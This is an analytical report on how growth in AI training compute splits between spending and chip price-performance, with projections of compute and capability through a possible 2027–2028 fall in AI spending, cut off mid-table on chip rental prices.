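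In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that training compute for frontier language models, the most advanced of their time, had grown by a factor of about 5 a year since 2020. It estimated that training cost had grown by a factor of 3.5 a year. AI chips have delivered 49% more performance per dollar each year since 2023, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Multiplying the growth in cost by the growth in performance per dollar gives 3.5 × 1.49 = 5.2, close to the estimated growth in compute.

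Comparing the percentages directly would give the wrong shares. Training compute grows 400% a year and price-performance 49%, which seems to give better chips only an eighth of the credit. But the extra money also buys better chips, and that combined gain belongs to both factors. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so each factor gets a definite share:

price-performance: ln 1.49 ÷ ln 5 = 0.40 ÷ 1.61 = 25%

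spending: ln 3.5 ÷ ln 5 = 1.25 ÷ 1.61 = 78%

The shares add up to 103% because the three rates are separate estimates. The share of price-performance ranges from 19% to 31% across the 90% interval for chips. Epoch AI's 90% interval for growth in training compute is 4 to 6 times a year, which puts the share between 22% and 29% if chips improve at 49% a year. The rates match closely partly by luck, since the chip data start three years after the training data.

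The spending estimate is the less certain of the two. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that costs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, or about 3 excluding models trained on Google's chips, whose costs are harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, published the same year, put growth in training compute at 4–5 times a year. If compute grew 4.5 times a year, spending would account for 58% of that growth using the lower cost estimate and 73% using the higher one. Spending has the larger share either way, as it does in Epoch AI's longer series, in which training compute grows 4.4 times a year from 2010.

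### What the cost of a run includes

Developers keep their chips after a training run ends, so Cottier and colleagues charge each run only for the value its hardware loses during the run. They estimate that the hardware used to train OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, but the run cost $40 million, including electricity.

This method can distort cost estimates in a bust, because it makes training appear cheaper when chips improve more slowly. Cottier and colleagues assume that hardware loses value as better chips come out, at a rate that leaves it worth 72% of its price after a year. If chips improved by only 10% a year, that figure would be 91%, and the same training run would appear to cost about a third as much, even though the developer had paid the same for the chips. Purchase cost is therefore a safer basis for projections through a slowdown.

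Chips are also only part of the bill. They made up 44% of the cost of hardware and energy in Cottier and colleagues' data, with the rest going on servers, networking and electricity. Epoch AI's 49% covers the chip and the card or module it sits on. If everything else improved by 25% a year, a dollar spent on the whole system would buy about 35% more each year:

1 ÷ (0.44 ÷ 1.49 + 0.56 ÷ 1.25) = 1.35

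### More chips, faster chips and longer runs

Epoch AI has also divided the growth of training compute without using prices. This version covers leading models of all kinds from 2018, not only language models.

| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed per chip | 1.41 | 1.36–1.48 | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69 | 1.50–1.91 | 41% |
| Length of the run | 1.53 | 1.37–1.71 | 33% |

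The three rates multiply to 3.6, less than the 4.2 that Epoch AI measures directly for the same kind of models, because many developers publish only some of these details. For models with all three details, the product grows by a factor of 4.3 a year. Epoch AI leaves out *utilisation*, the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a run achieves. It seems to have risen by about 10% a year, based on data from only 22 models.

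More chips and longer runs both cost money, and together they supply 73% of the growth. That agrees well with the first split. The 27% for speed per chip looks like the 25% for price-performance, but they measure different things:

speed per chip = price per chip × performance per dollar

If a new chip is twice as fast but costs twice as much, a dollar buys no more computing than before. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 is about 200 times as fast as the company's 2016 P100 and costs 5.5 times as much after inflation, so it delivers about 37 times the performance per dollar. On a logarithmic scale, roughly a third of the gain in speed came from paying more for each chip.

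The two published rates can't be combined either, because the speed figure covers chips used in training runs since 2018, while the performance-per-dollar figure covers all AI chips sold since 2023. If speed grew 1.41x a year and performance per dollar grew 1.49x, chip prices would have fallen 5% a year, when they actually rose.

Longer runs count as spending in the first split because they use up more of the chips' value, but they don't require a developer to buy anything. But runs can't keep getting longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that the largest runs could last a full year by around 2029, and that anything longer is unlikely. If runs stopped getting longer, growth in the table would drop from 3.6 to 2.4 times a year, even if spending on chips kept rising as before.

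Price-performance matters more for the world's total supply of AI computing than for the largest training runs. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, so better value supplies 44% of that growth:

ln 1.49 ÷ ln 2.5 = 0.44

The rest implies that spending on AI chips grew by about 68% a year. The leading developers' budgets have grown much faster. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that spending on compute, including compute for serving customers, has grown fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. These companies are taking a rising share of the world's AI chips, another source of growth that must eventually run out.

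### How Epoch AI arrives at 49%

Epoch AI's figure for each quarter is in effect an average of the chips' performance per dollar, weighted by how much buyers spent on each. In the last quarter of 2025 the calculation looked like this, with Nvidia's H100 chip at its 2025 price set to 1:

| Chip | Performance per dollar | Spending (billions) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 1.00 | $0.61 | 0.6 |
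| Nvidia GB200 | 1.76 | $15.51 | 27.3 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.33 | $32.03 | 74.6 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.38 | $1.34 | 5.9 |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.88 | $1.63 | 9.6 |
| Other | 2.42 | $9.00 | 21.8 |
| All chips | 2.32 | $60.12 | 139.8 |

The 49% is the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithms of twelve such averages, from the first quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2025. Without the inflation adjustment, it would be 45%.

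Almost all of the growth in price-performance comes from buyers moving to newer chips. Epoch AI's data put the H100's price at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025, but keep every other chip's price constant for as long as it sells. After inflation, the H100's price fell only about 8% a year. A matched-model index of AI chips would therefore have shown slow progress, as the official index did for Intel's processors after 2010.

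Treating each chip's price as fixed is a reasonable shortcut in a boom, when makers have little reason to discount. In a bust, the series would miss price cuts on chips already on sale, much as list prices do.

### A flat period and then a jump

The 49% is an average of two very different periods. Price-performance grew by about 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips, which includes the GB200 and GB300. The growth rates in this table compare one row with the next.

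| Quarter | Average performance per dollar | Growth per year since the previous row | Blackwell's share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, first | 0.92 | – | 0% |
| 2024, second | 0.98 | 5% | 0% |
| 2024, fourth | 1.29 | 75% | 20% |
| 2025, second | 1.96 | 132% | 60% |
| 2025, fourth | 2.32 | 40% | 79% |

American export controls account for a little of the jump. In mid-2024 about a tenth of spending went on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China to comply with the controls. It offered only about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. Sales had stopped by the end of 2025, which explains roughly 9% of the logarithmic gain over those eighteen months.

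Price-performance grew only 40% a year from the first quarter to the last. The fitted line gives 49% because the averages stayed low for the first half of the period and were high at the end. Farmer and Lafond's model estimates a trend from its end points alone, so it would give 40%. Using that rate would reduce price-performance's share of the growth in training compute from 25% to 21%.

The 90% interval probably also understates the uncertainty. It comes from resampling twelve quarters that contain one change of generation, so we can infer little from it about how good the next generation will be.

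The next change of chip generation had just begun in autumn 2026. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reports the first large sales of Rubin, Blackwell's successor. That $20 billion was 19% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the quarter, about the share of AI chip spending that Blackwell had reached in late 2024. Epoch AI had already suggested that a possible slowdown in the growth of computing power sold might be a lull between generations. If a bust began during such a lull, flat price-performance could easily be mistaken for an effect of the bust, and a new generation arriving partway through could hide damage the bust had done.

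Older estimates also make 49% look slightly high. In 2022, Epoch AI examined 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 and found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.5 years, or grew about 33% a year. For the processors that AI researchers used, it doubled every 2.1 years, or grew 40% a year. A 49% rate would double it every 1.7 years. The new series grew 40% a year between its first and last points, which matches the old estimate for AI researchers' processors. The comparison is loose because the old study counted each processor model once, regardless of sales. Still, there is no strong evidence that progress has sped up, and a forecaster could reasonably use 40% as the central rate and 49% as an optimistic one.

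### Lower-precision arithmetic

AI chips can do more calculations per second when each number has fewer bits, so developers have moved from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit and 8-bit ones. Epoch AI removes most of the resulting speed gain from its measure by multiplying a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 2,000 trillion 8-bit ones, scores 16,000 trillion in both cases.

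The 49% therefore leaves out the gain developers get from lower precision. A company that switches its training from 16 to 8 bits doubles the operations it gets per dollar, with no change in Epoch AI's measure. But it can halve the precision only a few times. Going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings, which multiply operations per dollar by eight at most, and each one makes the arithmetic less precise. Cottier and colleagues likewise treat the gains from lower precision as one-time and leave them out of their long-run rate.

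The measure can also overstate improvement, because it uses peak speed. A hypothetical chip that performs 100 trillion 8-bit operations per second would score 800 trillion. If its successor were no faster at 8 bits but performed 300 trillion 4-bit operations per second, the score would rise to 1,200 trillion. A developer that can't train reliably with 4-bit numbers would gain nothing from that 50% increase.

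### What a fall in Nvidia's margin could add

Nvidia's *gross margin*, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 74.8% in the quarter that ended in October 2026. Its prices were therefore about four times production cost:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.748) = 4.0

Nvidia's markup was about 3 after counting research and other overheads, as the economists did for Intel. Its gross margin was about 75% in the autumn of 2024, just before Blackwell sales took off, and 73.4% a year later, so the jump in price-performance came from better chips and not from Nvidia accepting less profit.

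That leaves a lot of room for price cuts. The next table converts each cut into years of progress at 49% a year, assuming production costs stay the same.

| Gross margin | Price ÷ production cost | Performance per dollar | Equivalent progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 4.0 | 1.0 | – |
| 60% | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 years |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.7 years |
| 30% | 1.4 | 2.8 | 2.6 years |

Google's chips give some idea of what buyers could get without Nvidia's margin. At the procurement cost Epoch AI uses for Google's chips, the TPU v6e delivers 3.6 trillion bit-operations per second per dollar, 2.6 times the 1.4 trillion that the average chip sold in late 2025 delivered. That difference equals about 2.4 years of progress in price-performance.

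Only part of that gap is margin, because the TPU is a different design and its price leaves out Google's development costs. An outside customer would also pay more than Google does. Even so, a one-time price-performance gain of 1.5 to 2 times seems plausible if AI chip orders collapsed and Nvidia had to compete for the remaining ones. That is at most about two years of normal progress, and it would reverse if margins recovered.

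The difference in accounting can also make price-performance appear to improve when it hasn't. If buyers had moved a tenth of their late-2025 spending from the GB300 to the TPU v6e, Epoch AI's average would have risen by 15% without any chip improving or getting cheaper. The shift is already under way. The TPUs that Google's partner Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 had twice the total computing power of those it shipped in the second. Google benefits from the low cost, but a developer renting the chips from Google may not.

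A lower margin doesn't always mean a better deal, either. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* gives the company's forecast of a 71–72% gross margin for the following quarter. The cause is the rising cost of memory, according to TMTPost's *英伟达：伴随产品涨价落地与新一代高毛利产品放量，2028财年毛利率将修复至72%-73%* (2026). At constant prices, that drop would mean production costs had risen by about 13%:

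(1 − 0.715) ÷ (1 − 0.748) = 1.13

*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang 'rips the Band-Aid off'* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, forecast a margin of 72–73% for the next financial year. TMTPost attributes the expected recovery partly to higher prices for Nvidia's products. Nvidia's customers could therefore pay more for the same chips in 2027 while Nvidia's margin stays below its 2026 level.

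## Projecting AI training compute through a fall in spending

AI companies were still raising their capital spending in December 2026. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, a record and 84% more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). They plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, and their early statements about 2027 point to another large rise. Microsoft was the only one of the four to lower its plan in October, by $5 billion, and it blamed late deliveries of capacity from other companies. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) quotes Microsoft's finance chief as saying that demand still exceeds supply.

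### Falling shares and dearer credit

Share prices have fallen, though. Alphabet, Google's parent, lost almost 13% in one day in late October, its worst day ever, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled. By early November, the S&P 500 was about 6% below its October peak, based on figures in Ma (2026), *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year*.

The companies are also running out of spare cash. The four companies' combined free cash flow, which is what remains after running costs and capital spending, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. Amazon, Google and Meta each had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. The credit-rating firm S&P expects the six largest builders of AI data centres to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029, according to 界面新闻's *标普：超大规模云服务商AI基础设施投资2027年将超1.3万亿美元* (2026).

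They therefore depend more on lenders, who have become choosier. 智通财经's *小摩：AI资本开支持续扩张 科技企业今年发债规模或达5400亿美元* (2026) reports that investors had to absorb about $75 billion of extra bonds in June and July, and that some large cloud companies' interest costs rose by about 0.15 percentage points relative to government bonds. That adds only $15 million a year on $10 billion of debt. Weaker borrowers have to pay much more. Oracle's bonds traded close to junk levels after a downgrade, and some of the newer companies that rent out AI chips pay up to 15% interest, or $1.5 billion a year on the same amount of debt.

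If credit tightens further, these weaker companies will probably be the first to cut spending. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, has already lowered its forecast of 2030 spending on AI chips to $923 billion. EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026) reports that the firm cited tighter financing, slower revenue growth at AI developers and delays to 5.8 gigawatts of American data centres.

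### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

Forecasters agree that spending will rise in 2027 but disagree about how much. Those who look further ahead expect growth to slow sharply in 2028.

| Forecaster | What the forecast covers | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | All AI-related capital spending | Nearly doubles, to $1.4 trillion | Quarterly growth close to zero by early in the year |
| TrendForce | Nine American and Chinese cloud companies | +60%, to over $1.5 trillion | – |
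| Goldman Sachs | The largest AI companies | +50%, to $1.2 trillion | – |
| Morgan Stanley | Five American companies | $1.2 trillion | $1.4 trillion |
| UBS | The largest cloud companies | +25% | +6% |
| Entext | The largest AI companies | About +25% | – |
| Capital Economics | The largest cloud companies | $1 trillion or more, from $800 billion | About −10% |

*算力狂欢的“倒计时”，投行测算AI资本开支拐点渐近* (文, 2026) compares the forecasts from JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and Entext. TrendForce's forecast comes from *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* (Telecompaper), Morgan Stanley's from *大摩：明年五大云厂资本开支1.2万亿美元、2028年1.4万亿美元，算力翻四倍* (钛媒体, 2026), and Capital Economics' from *凯投宏观：AI投资明年将放缓，2028年恐下滑10%* (新浪财经, 2026). *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth* (Read) gives the UBS figures. The forecasts cover different companies, so their growth rates are easier to compare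 than their totals.

Capital Economics is the only one of these to predict a fall, and the 10% fall it predicts would not count as a bust by the definition used here. It argues that AI revenue from outside customers would have to grow tenfold by 2030, or almost 80% a year for four years, to justify the spending.

*AI崩盘终极推演*, by 董, reports that TS Lombard, an investment research firm, thinks the boom could end in a crash in early 2028 even if spending only grows more slowly. Much of the AI industry's revenue comes from other AI companies' capital spending, so slower growth in spending would make results look worse and frighten lenders. TS Lombard estimates that the crash would lower American GDP by about 2%. Capital Economics expects its 10% fall in spending to take only 0.1 points off growth, so TS Lombard must be assuming a much steeper fall.

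Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) describes a survey of economists in which the most common answer for the start of the next American recession was 2029 or later. The economists named a collapse in AI spending as its likely cause.

### From dollars to training compute

A spending forecast becomes a forecast of training compute in five steps.

1. Choose a spending path, in dollars adjusted for general inflation. It should cover computing equipment, which takes only part of capital spending. Google put about 65% of its technical investment in the third quarter into servers and networking and the rest into data centres.
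2. Choose a path for price-performance, with any temporary discount or shortage as a separate term. Morgan Stanley, for example, raised its spending forecasts partly because AI chips had become about 20% more expensive. If buyers got nothing for the extra money, a gain of 49% would shrink to 24%, because 1.49 ÷ 1.20 = 1.24.
3. Multiply the two to get the compute flow, the computing power bought that year.
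4. Add the flow to the stock of working chips and subtract the chips that owners retire.
5. Decide what share of the stock's output goes to the largest training run.

In symbols, if s is the ratio of this year's spending to last year's, p is the same ratio for price-performance, and q is the share for training, then

flow this year = flow last year × s × p

stock this year = stock last year − retirements + flow this year

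training compute = a year's output of the stock × q

The simplest case is a developer that keeps spending the same amount on each new training run. Its training compute then grows only as fast as price-performance, or 1.49 times a year at Epoch AI's recent rate. A tenfold increase takes

ln 10 ÷ ln 1.49 = 5.8 years

At the recent growth rate of 5 times a year, training compute increases tenfold in 1.4 years. If spending stopped growing, even without a bust, compute would grow only as fast as price-performance. At an improvement of 40% a year, which fits the longer record better, a tenfold increase would take 6.8 years.

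### One year of falling spending

Suppose spending on AI chips falls by 31% in a year, as American investment in communications equipment did after 2000. If price-performance improves by 49%, the flow hardly changes:

0.69 × 1.49 = 1.03

The total stock of AI computing power keeps growing. The computing power of AI chips sold annually has grown by a factor of 2.5 each year, so if buyers added 100 units last year, they added 40 the year before, 16 the year before that, and so on, for a total of 167. Before subtracting retired chips, another 103 units would increase the stock by 62%, compared with 150% in a normal year.

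Retiring old chips makes little difference to total compute at first. Google expects its servers to last six years. After years of 2.5-fold annual growth, chips older than that supply only about 0.4% of the total, because (1 ÷ 2.5)⁶ ≈ 0.004.

The outcome depends more on what happens to price-performance. Each row of the table assumes the same 31% fall in spending.

| Price-performance during the bust | Yearly gain | Flow compared with the year before | Growth of the stock |
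|---|---|---|---|
| Improves at the recent rate | 1.49 | 1.03 | 62% |
| Improves at the longer-run rate | 1.40 | 0.97 | 58% |
| Follows Wright's formula | 1.19 | 0.82 | 49% |
| Stalls between chip generations | 1.06 | 0.73 | 44% |
| Improves at the recent rate while chipmakers cut prices by a third | 2.24 | 1.54 | 93% |

The third row needs some explanation. If experience alone explains the 49% gain, and cumulative production has been growing 2.5 times a year, the exponent in Wright's formula is ln 1.49 ÷ ln 2.5 = 0.435. In the bust, cumulative production grows more slowly, so chips improve less, so the same money buys fewer of them, which slows production further. The two effects settle at a gain of 19%, with cumulative production up 49%:

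1.49^0.435 = 1.19

That is the pessimistic case if the trend runs into no technical problems. The stall in the fourth row is worse, but it could happen without a bust, as one did in 2023 and early 2024.

The last row uses the smaller of the two discounts that seemed plausible if Nvidia had to compete for orders. This discount would make the first year of a bust look surprisingly good. But if margins recovered the next year, the higher prices would offset the usual improvement in chips, leaving price-performance almost unchanged (1.49 ÷ 1.5 = 0.99).

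### Three years of lower spending

Over a longer period, the missing growth in spending reduces compute more than the fall itself does. The next table starts from a stock of 100 and again leaves out retirements. Price-performance improves by 49% a year in every row except the last.

| Spending on AI chips | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 68% a year, as it has recently | 250 | 625 | 1,563 |
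| Stays flat | 189 | 323 | 521 |
| Falls 31%, then stays there | 162 | 254 | 391 |
| Falls 31%, then stays there, with price-performance up only 6% a year | 144 | 190 | 240 |

By the third year, flat spending leaves the stock of compute at a third of its trend level. A 31% cut in spending lowers it by another quarter, while a long stall in price-performance lowers it by a further 39%. Whether the cost trend persists therefore matters more in a long slump than in a one-year slump.

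The forecasts for 2027 and 2028 look mild by comparison. Take Capital Economics' path as a 25% rise followed by a 10% fall. With price-performance improving at 49% a year, buyers in 2028 would still get 2.5 times as much computing power as in 2026:

1.25 × 0.90 × 1.49² = 2.5

UBS's path would give 2.9 times as much, compared with 6.25 times if the recent trend continued for two more years. These forecasts therefore imply a large slowdown even though neither includes a bust.

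### How soon a cut would be felt

Companies order computing power well before they use it, so a cut in spending could be slow to affect training compute. Epoch AI finds that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about 2.1 years to build, and Morgan Stanley thinks building times are stretching to three years. Companies raise the money even earlier. JPMorgan expects much of their 2027 borrowing to pay for projects in 2028.

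Benjamin Todd, who has written about the possible effects of a crash in AI shares, argues that much of the coming growth in compute will come from investment already made. If companies cut capital spending now, he suggests, the effects might not appear for a couple of years, and further advances in AI might have revived investment by then. He adds that shares could crash without investment falling much, because the large cloud companies' revenues don't depend heavily on the business cycle. He now thinks this is less likely than he once did, because more of the spending relies on debt and it takes up more of the companies' revenue. The cash-flow figures for 2026 support his change of mind.

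At the end of September, Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, more than four times its planned capital spending for 2026. It had also agreed to $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not yet begun. But the commitments include inventory and energy as well as computing equipment, and they extend over several years. How much Google could cancel or postpone matters more than the total.

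Todd's delay of a couple of years seems right for buildings and power supplies, but too long for chips. Epoch AI puts the usual wait for tens of thousands of chips at about half a year. A company that ran short of money could therefore finish a building and leave part of it empty. Network owners did something similar after 2000. They had plenty of fibre to connect, but the capacity of the long-distance multiplexers they bought fell by half within a year.

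If contracts did protect chip orders for a year, they would help a great deal. If the 31% fall came one year later, after another year of normal growth, the stock at the end of the second year would be 404 instead of 254. That is also more than the 323 it would reach if spending stayed flat from the start and never fell.

Compute would also lag behind a recovery in spending, because new data centres take two years to build unless companies have sites ready. A bust would therefore hold back compute for longer if builders abandoned sites than if they only postponed chip orders, which would leave them with buildings that already have power connected.

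### A slowdown without a bust

Compute may grow more slowly even without a collapse in spending. Epoch AI bases its argument about lead times on how investors behave when returns are uncertain. They pay for perhaps a tenfold increase in compute rather than a thousandfold increase at once, wait for the resulting products to earn money, and then decide whether to continue.

Each of these rounds takes longer than the last because the projects are larger. A developer can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but it waits half a year to buy tens of thousands, one to two years for a large data centre, and about two years if chipmakers have to upgrade a factory. Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to a project's lead time. In its example, OpenAI's compute was growing 2.2 times a year in 2025. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster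 in around 2030, but longer lead times would delay that to about 2035.

Spending in 2026 doesn't show such a slowdown. TrendForce expects capital spending by the nine largest cloud companies to grow by 106% that year, and in October it raised its growth forecast for 2027 from 50% to 60%. Some of this growth comes from higher memory prices, so it overstates the growth in computing power. By Epoch AI's own measure, the computing power of chips sold grew about sixfold in 2023 but only 2.5-fold a year from 2024. That slowdown followed an exceptional surge when Nvidia's H100 first went on sale, so it is weak evidence that lead times slowed growth.

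The estimate of lead times is also uncertain. Epoch AI itself considers an effect half as large plausible, and notes that xAI built the first phase of its Colossus data centre in 122 days, compared with a more typical one to two years. Investors might also find ways to judge returns before products launch. Still, the reasoning about larger projects is sound, and the 5.8 gigawatts of delayed American data centres fit it well.

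How much of a slowdown to blame on a bust depends on how fast compute purchases would have grown without it. If they would have grown by a factor of 1.8 in the bust year, staying level leaves them 44% lower than they would have been. If they would have grown by a factor of 2.5, it leaves them 60% lower. A forecaster should choose the no-bust path first, since comparing a bust with an endless continuation of the recent boom makes its effect look too large.

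### Moving compute between uses

The largest training run uses only part of a developer's computing power. The rest serves customers or runs experiments, which are smaller training runs to test ideas. A developer can keep its largest runs growing for a while by taking capacity from customers and experiments. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that this could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another one to two years.

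A hypothetical example shows why this growth can't last. A developer has 100 units of compute and uses 15 for its largest training run and 85 for everything else. It wants its largest run to be five times bigger each year.

| | Compute, normal growth | Left after training | Compute, bust | Left after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 85 | 100 | 85 |
| Year 1 (run needs 75) | 220 | 145 | 162 | 87 |
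| Year 2 (run needs 375) | 484 | 109 | 254 | Not enough |
| Year 3 (run needs 1,875) | 1,065 | Not enough | 391 | Not enough |

If total compute grows 2.2 times a year, the developer can keep its largest models growing on schedule for two years. In the bust, it can do so for only one year, and customers and experiments get almost no additional compute. Growth in the largest models could therefore stay on schedule for the first year of a bust and then slow abruptly. Anyone tracking only the size of the largest training runs would notice the bust late.

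Which uses of computing a company cuts in a bust depends on its finances. Google's managers said in mid-2026 that the company's own AI chips went first to developing frontier models and then to Search, YouTube and its cloud customers, according to Statementdog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Google can keep that order while its other businesses make money. A developer that relies on investors might have to put paying customers first. But if customers also cut back, they would free some of that capacity for training at no extra cost.

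A bust could also concentrate compute in fewer companies. TS Lombard expects the largest technology companies to survive and the defaults to come from independent AI developers and companies that rent out chips. If worldwide purchases of compute stayed level but one strong company's share rose from 10% to 20%, that company's purchases would double. Frontier training compute would then depend more on the strongest buyer's purchases than on the total. Surplus chips from failed companies, discussed later, would increase the effect.

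Researchers need experiments to find better algorithms. A developer that takes compute from experiments could therefore train one large model on time but make slower progress on the next.

### From slower compute to slower capability

In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, an agent's time horizon depends on *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. Algorithms improve at a rate that depends on how much compute researchers have for experiments, and new ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out. Slower growth in compute for training and experiments therefore slows the growth of the time horizon in two ways, by making models smaller than they would otherwise be and by slowing improvements in algorithms.

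The model also assumes that time horizon rises as a constant power of effective compute, so each doubling of effective compute multiplies time horizon by the same amount. The researchers checked this with two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share nearly the same algorithms and differ mainly in compute. A single slope fitted to 30 data points explained 91% of the variation, or 95% after the researchers adjusted for how efficiently each model had used its training compute. The curve flattened a little for the largest models. Two families are a small sample, and the researchers don't consider the test decisive.

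OpenAI's compute for research and training grew at about the same rate as the time horizon from 2018 to 2025, when both doubled roughly every seven months. The model's rule for forecasting is therefore simple: a developer's time horizon grows at about the same rate as its research compute. If research spending stopped growing and price-performance improved by 49% a year, the time horizon would double every

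ln 2 ÷ ln 1.49 = 1.74 years

or 21 months. Going from tasks that take a week to tasks that take a month requires about two doublings, so it would take three and a half years instead of fourteen months.

The researchers' own scenario is milder because it uses OpenAI's spending projections, which keep compute close to trend until about 2028. It delays month-long tasks at 50% reliability by four years, from 2029 to 2033, and at 80% reliability by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because less of the progress towards them happens before the slowdown. The length of the delay therefore depends on when spending slows as well as on how much it slows. A bust in 2028 would delay month-long tasks less if agents were already close to managing them by then.

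### AI systems as research labour

The model leaves out research labour, whether human or AI, on the assumption that progress in algorithms is limited by compute and not by the number of people or AI systems with ideas to test. This simplification was reasonable when human staff did nearly all the research, but it is harder to defend in 2026, when developers use their own AI models for part of it.

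An appendix to the paper adds human labour, with a weight α between 0 and 1:

growth of algorithms = (λ/β) × [(1 − α) × growth of experimental compute + α × growth of labour]

The ratio λ/β measures how much algorithms improve for a given growth in research effort. The paper estimates that algorithms have improved about 3.5-fold a year, while compute has grown about 3.3-fold. If research staff grew by 50% a year and labour and compute have equal weight, λ/β must be about 1.57 to match the past rate of improvement. If compute growth then halves but companies keep hiring at the same pace, the time horizon grows at 56% of its old rate instead of 50%. Continued hiring therefore does little to soften the slowdown, and a bust would probably slow hiring too.

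AI systems that do research could change the result much more. Their numbers depend on how many chips are available to run them, so a bust would slow their growth too. But better algorithms also make these systems more productive, which leads to better algorithms. If the appendix is extended to AI systems that do all the research labour, the strength of this loop is α × λ/β. Progress still depends on growth in compute if this value is below 1, but can accelerate without it if the value is above 1. The paper explicitly rules out acceleration without growth in compute, known as a *software-only singularity*.

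| Weight of labour (α) | λ/β needed to match the past | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.31 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 1.57 | 0.78 |
| 0.6 | 1.74 | 1.04 |

Whether the forecast holds therefore depends on a small change in an unknown weight. Even at 0.78, the loop would eventually make algorithms improve several times as fast for any given growth in compute, which could more than offset a spending slowdown.

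The broad evidence from 2026 doesn't yet show such an effect. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks, has risen at a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, according to Epoch AI's figures from November 2026. Training compute kept growing at its usual rate over the same period. If AI researchers had made progress much less dependent on compute, the index should have started to rise faster. This test is weak, because a fitted line can hide a change in its last few months and developers may have stronger unreleased models.

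Google gives frontier development priority in using its chips, which also suggests that compute is still scarce in research. This partly supports the model's assumption, but other inputs may matter too.

Tying capability growth to compute growth is still a reasonable starting point for a bust in the next year or two. It is much less reliable for a forecast that runs to 2033, because AI systems could be doing most of the research by then. The 2033 date for month-long tasks is better treated as an estimate that assumes AI systems do little to speed up research. A forecaster who expects them to take over most research should choose an earlier date, even if spending falls.

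## Counting surplus chips as cheap compute after a bust

People who expect AI progress to survive a crash often point to the chips it would leave behind. Their argument has four steps:

1. A bust forces owners to sell or rent out chips cheaply.
2. The chips still work and are worth running.
3. Surviving developers can use them for training.
4. Training compute therefore falls by less than spending.

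The projections in the previous section already include surplus chips, because they include every installed chip until its owner retires it. Adding surplus chips to the projected stock would therefore count them twice. When a bankrupt company sells a chip to a healthy one, the world's total stays the same, and the sale can change only who uses the chip and whether it runs or sits idle.

### Chip rents since 2023

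Rents for Nvidia's H100 fell for two and a half years and then rose sharply. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives these prices per chip-hour:

| Period | Index of the whole rental market | One-year contracts |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, first half | – | $2.70–3.40 |
| 2023, second half | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
| 2024, second quarter | $4.77 | $2.20–2.50 |
| 2024, fourth quarter | $3.91 | $1.90–2.10 |
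| 2025, second quarter | $3.34 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | – | $2.10–2.70 |

The midpoint of the one-year range fell from $3.05 to $1.70, or about 21% a year. By April 2026 the H100's price had risen back to $2.40, although most people in the industry had expected it to keep falling as Blackwell chips arrived. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) attributes the rise to demand from AI agents and from image and video generation. Expensive memory also pushed up server prices, so some operators delayed or abandoned new capacity.

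The market-wide index did not show this rise because companies that rent out chips by the hour rarely change their posted prices. In early 2026 they sold out without raising them. In a bust, list prices could likewise stay unchanged while chips sit idle, hiding a fall in the market price. Prices from completed rentals are a better guide. In mid-October 2026 they averaged $2.74 an hour for an H100, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

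Rental prices for newer chips rose sharply during 2026 and then fell in the autumn. *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026) gives figures from Ornn, a firm that tracks completed rentals. The peaks below are calculated from the reported falls.

| Chip | Autumn peak | 23 November | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | $7.77 | $6.53 | −16% |
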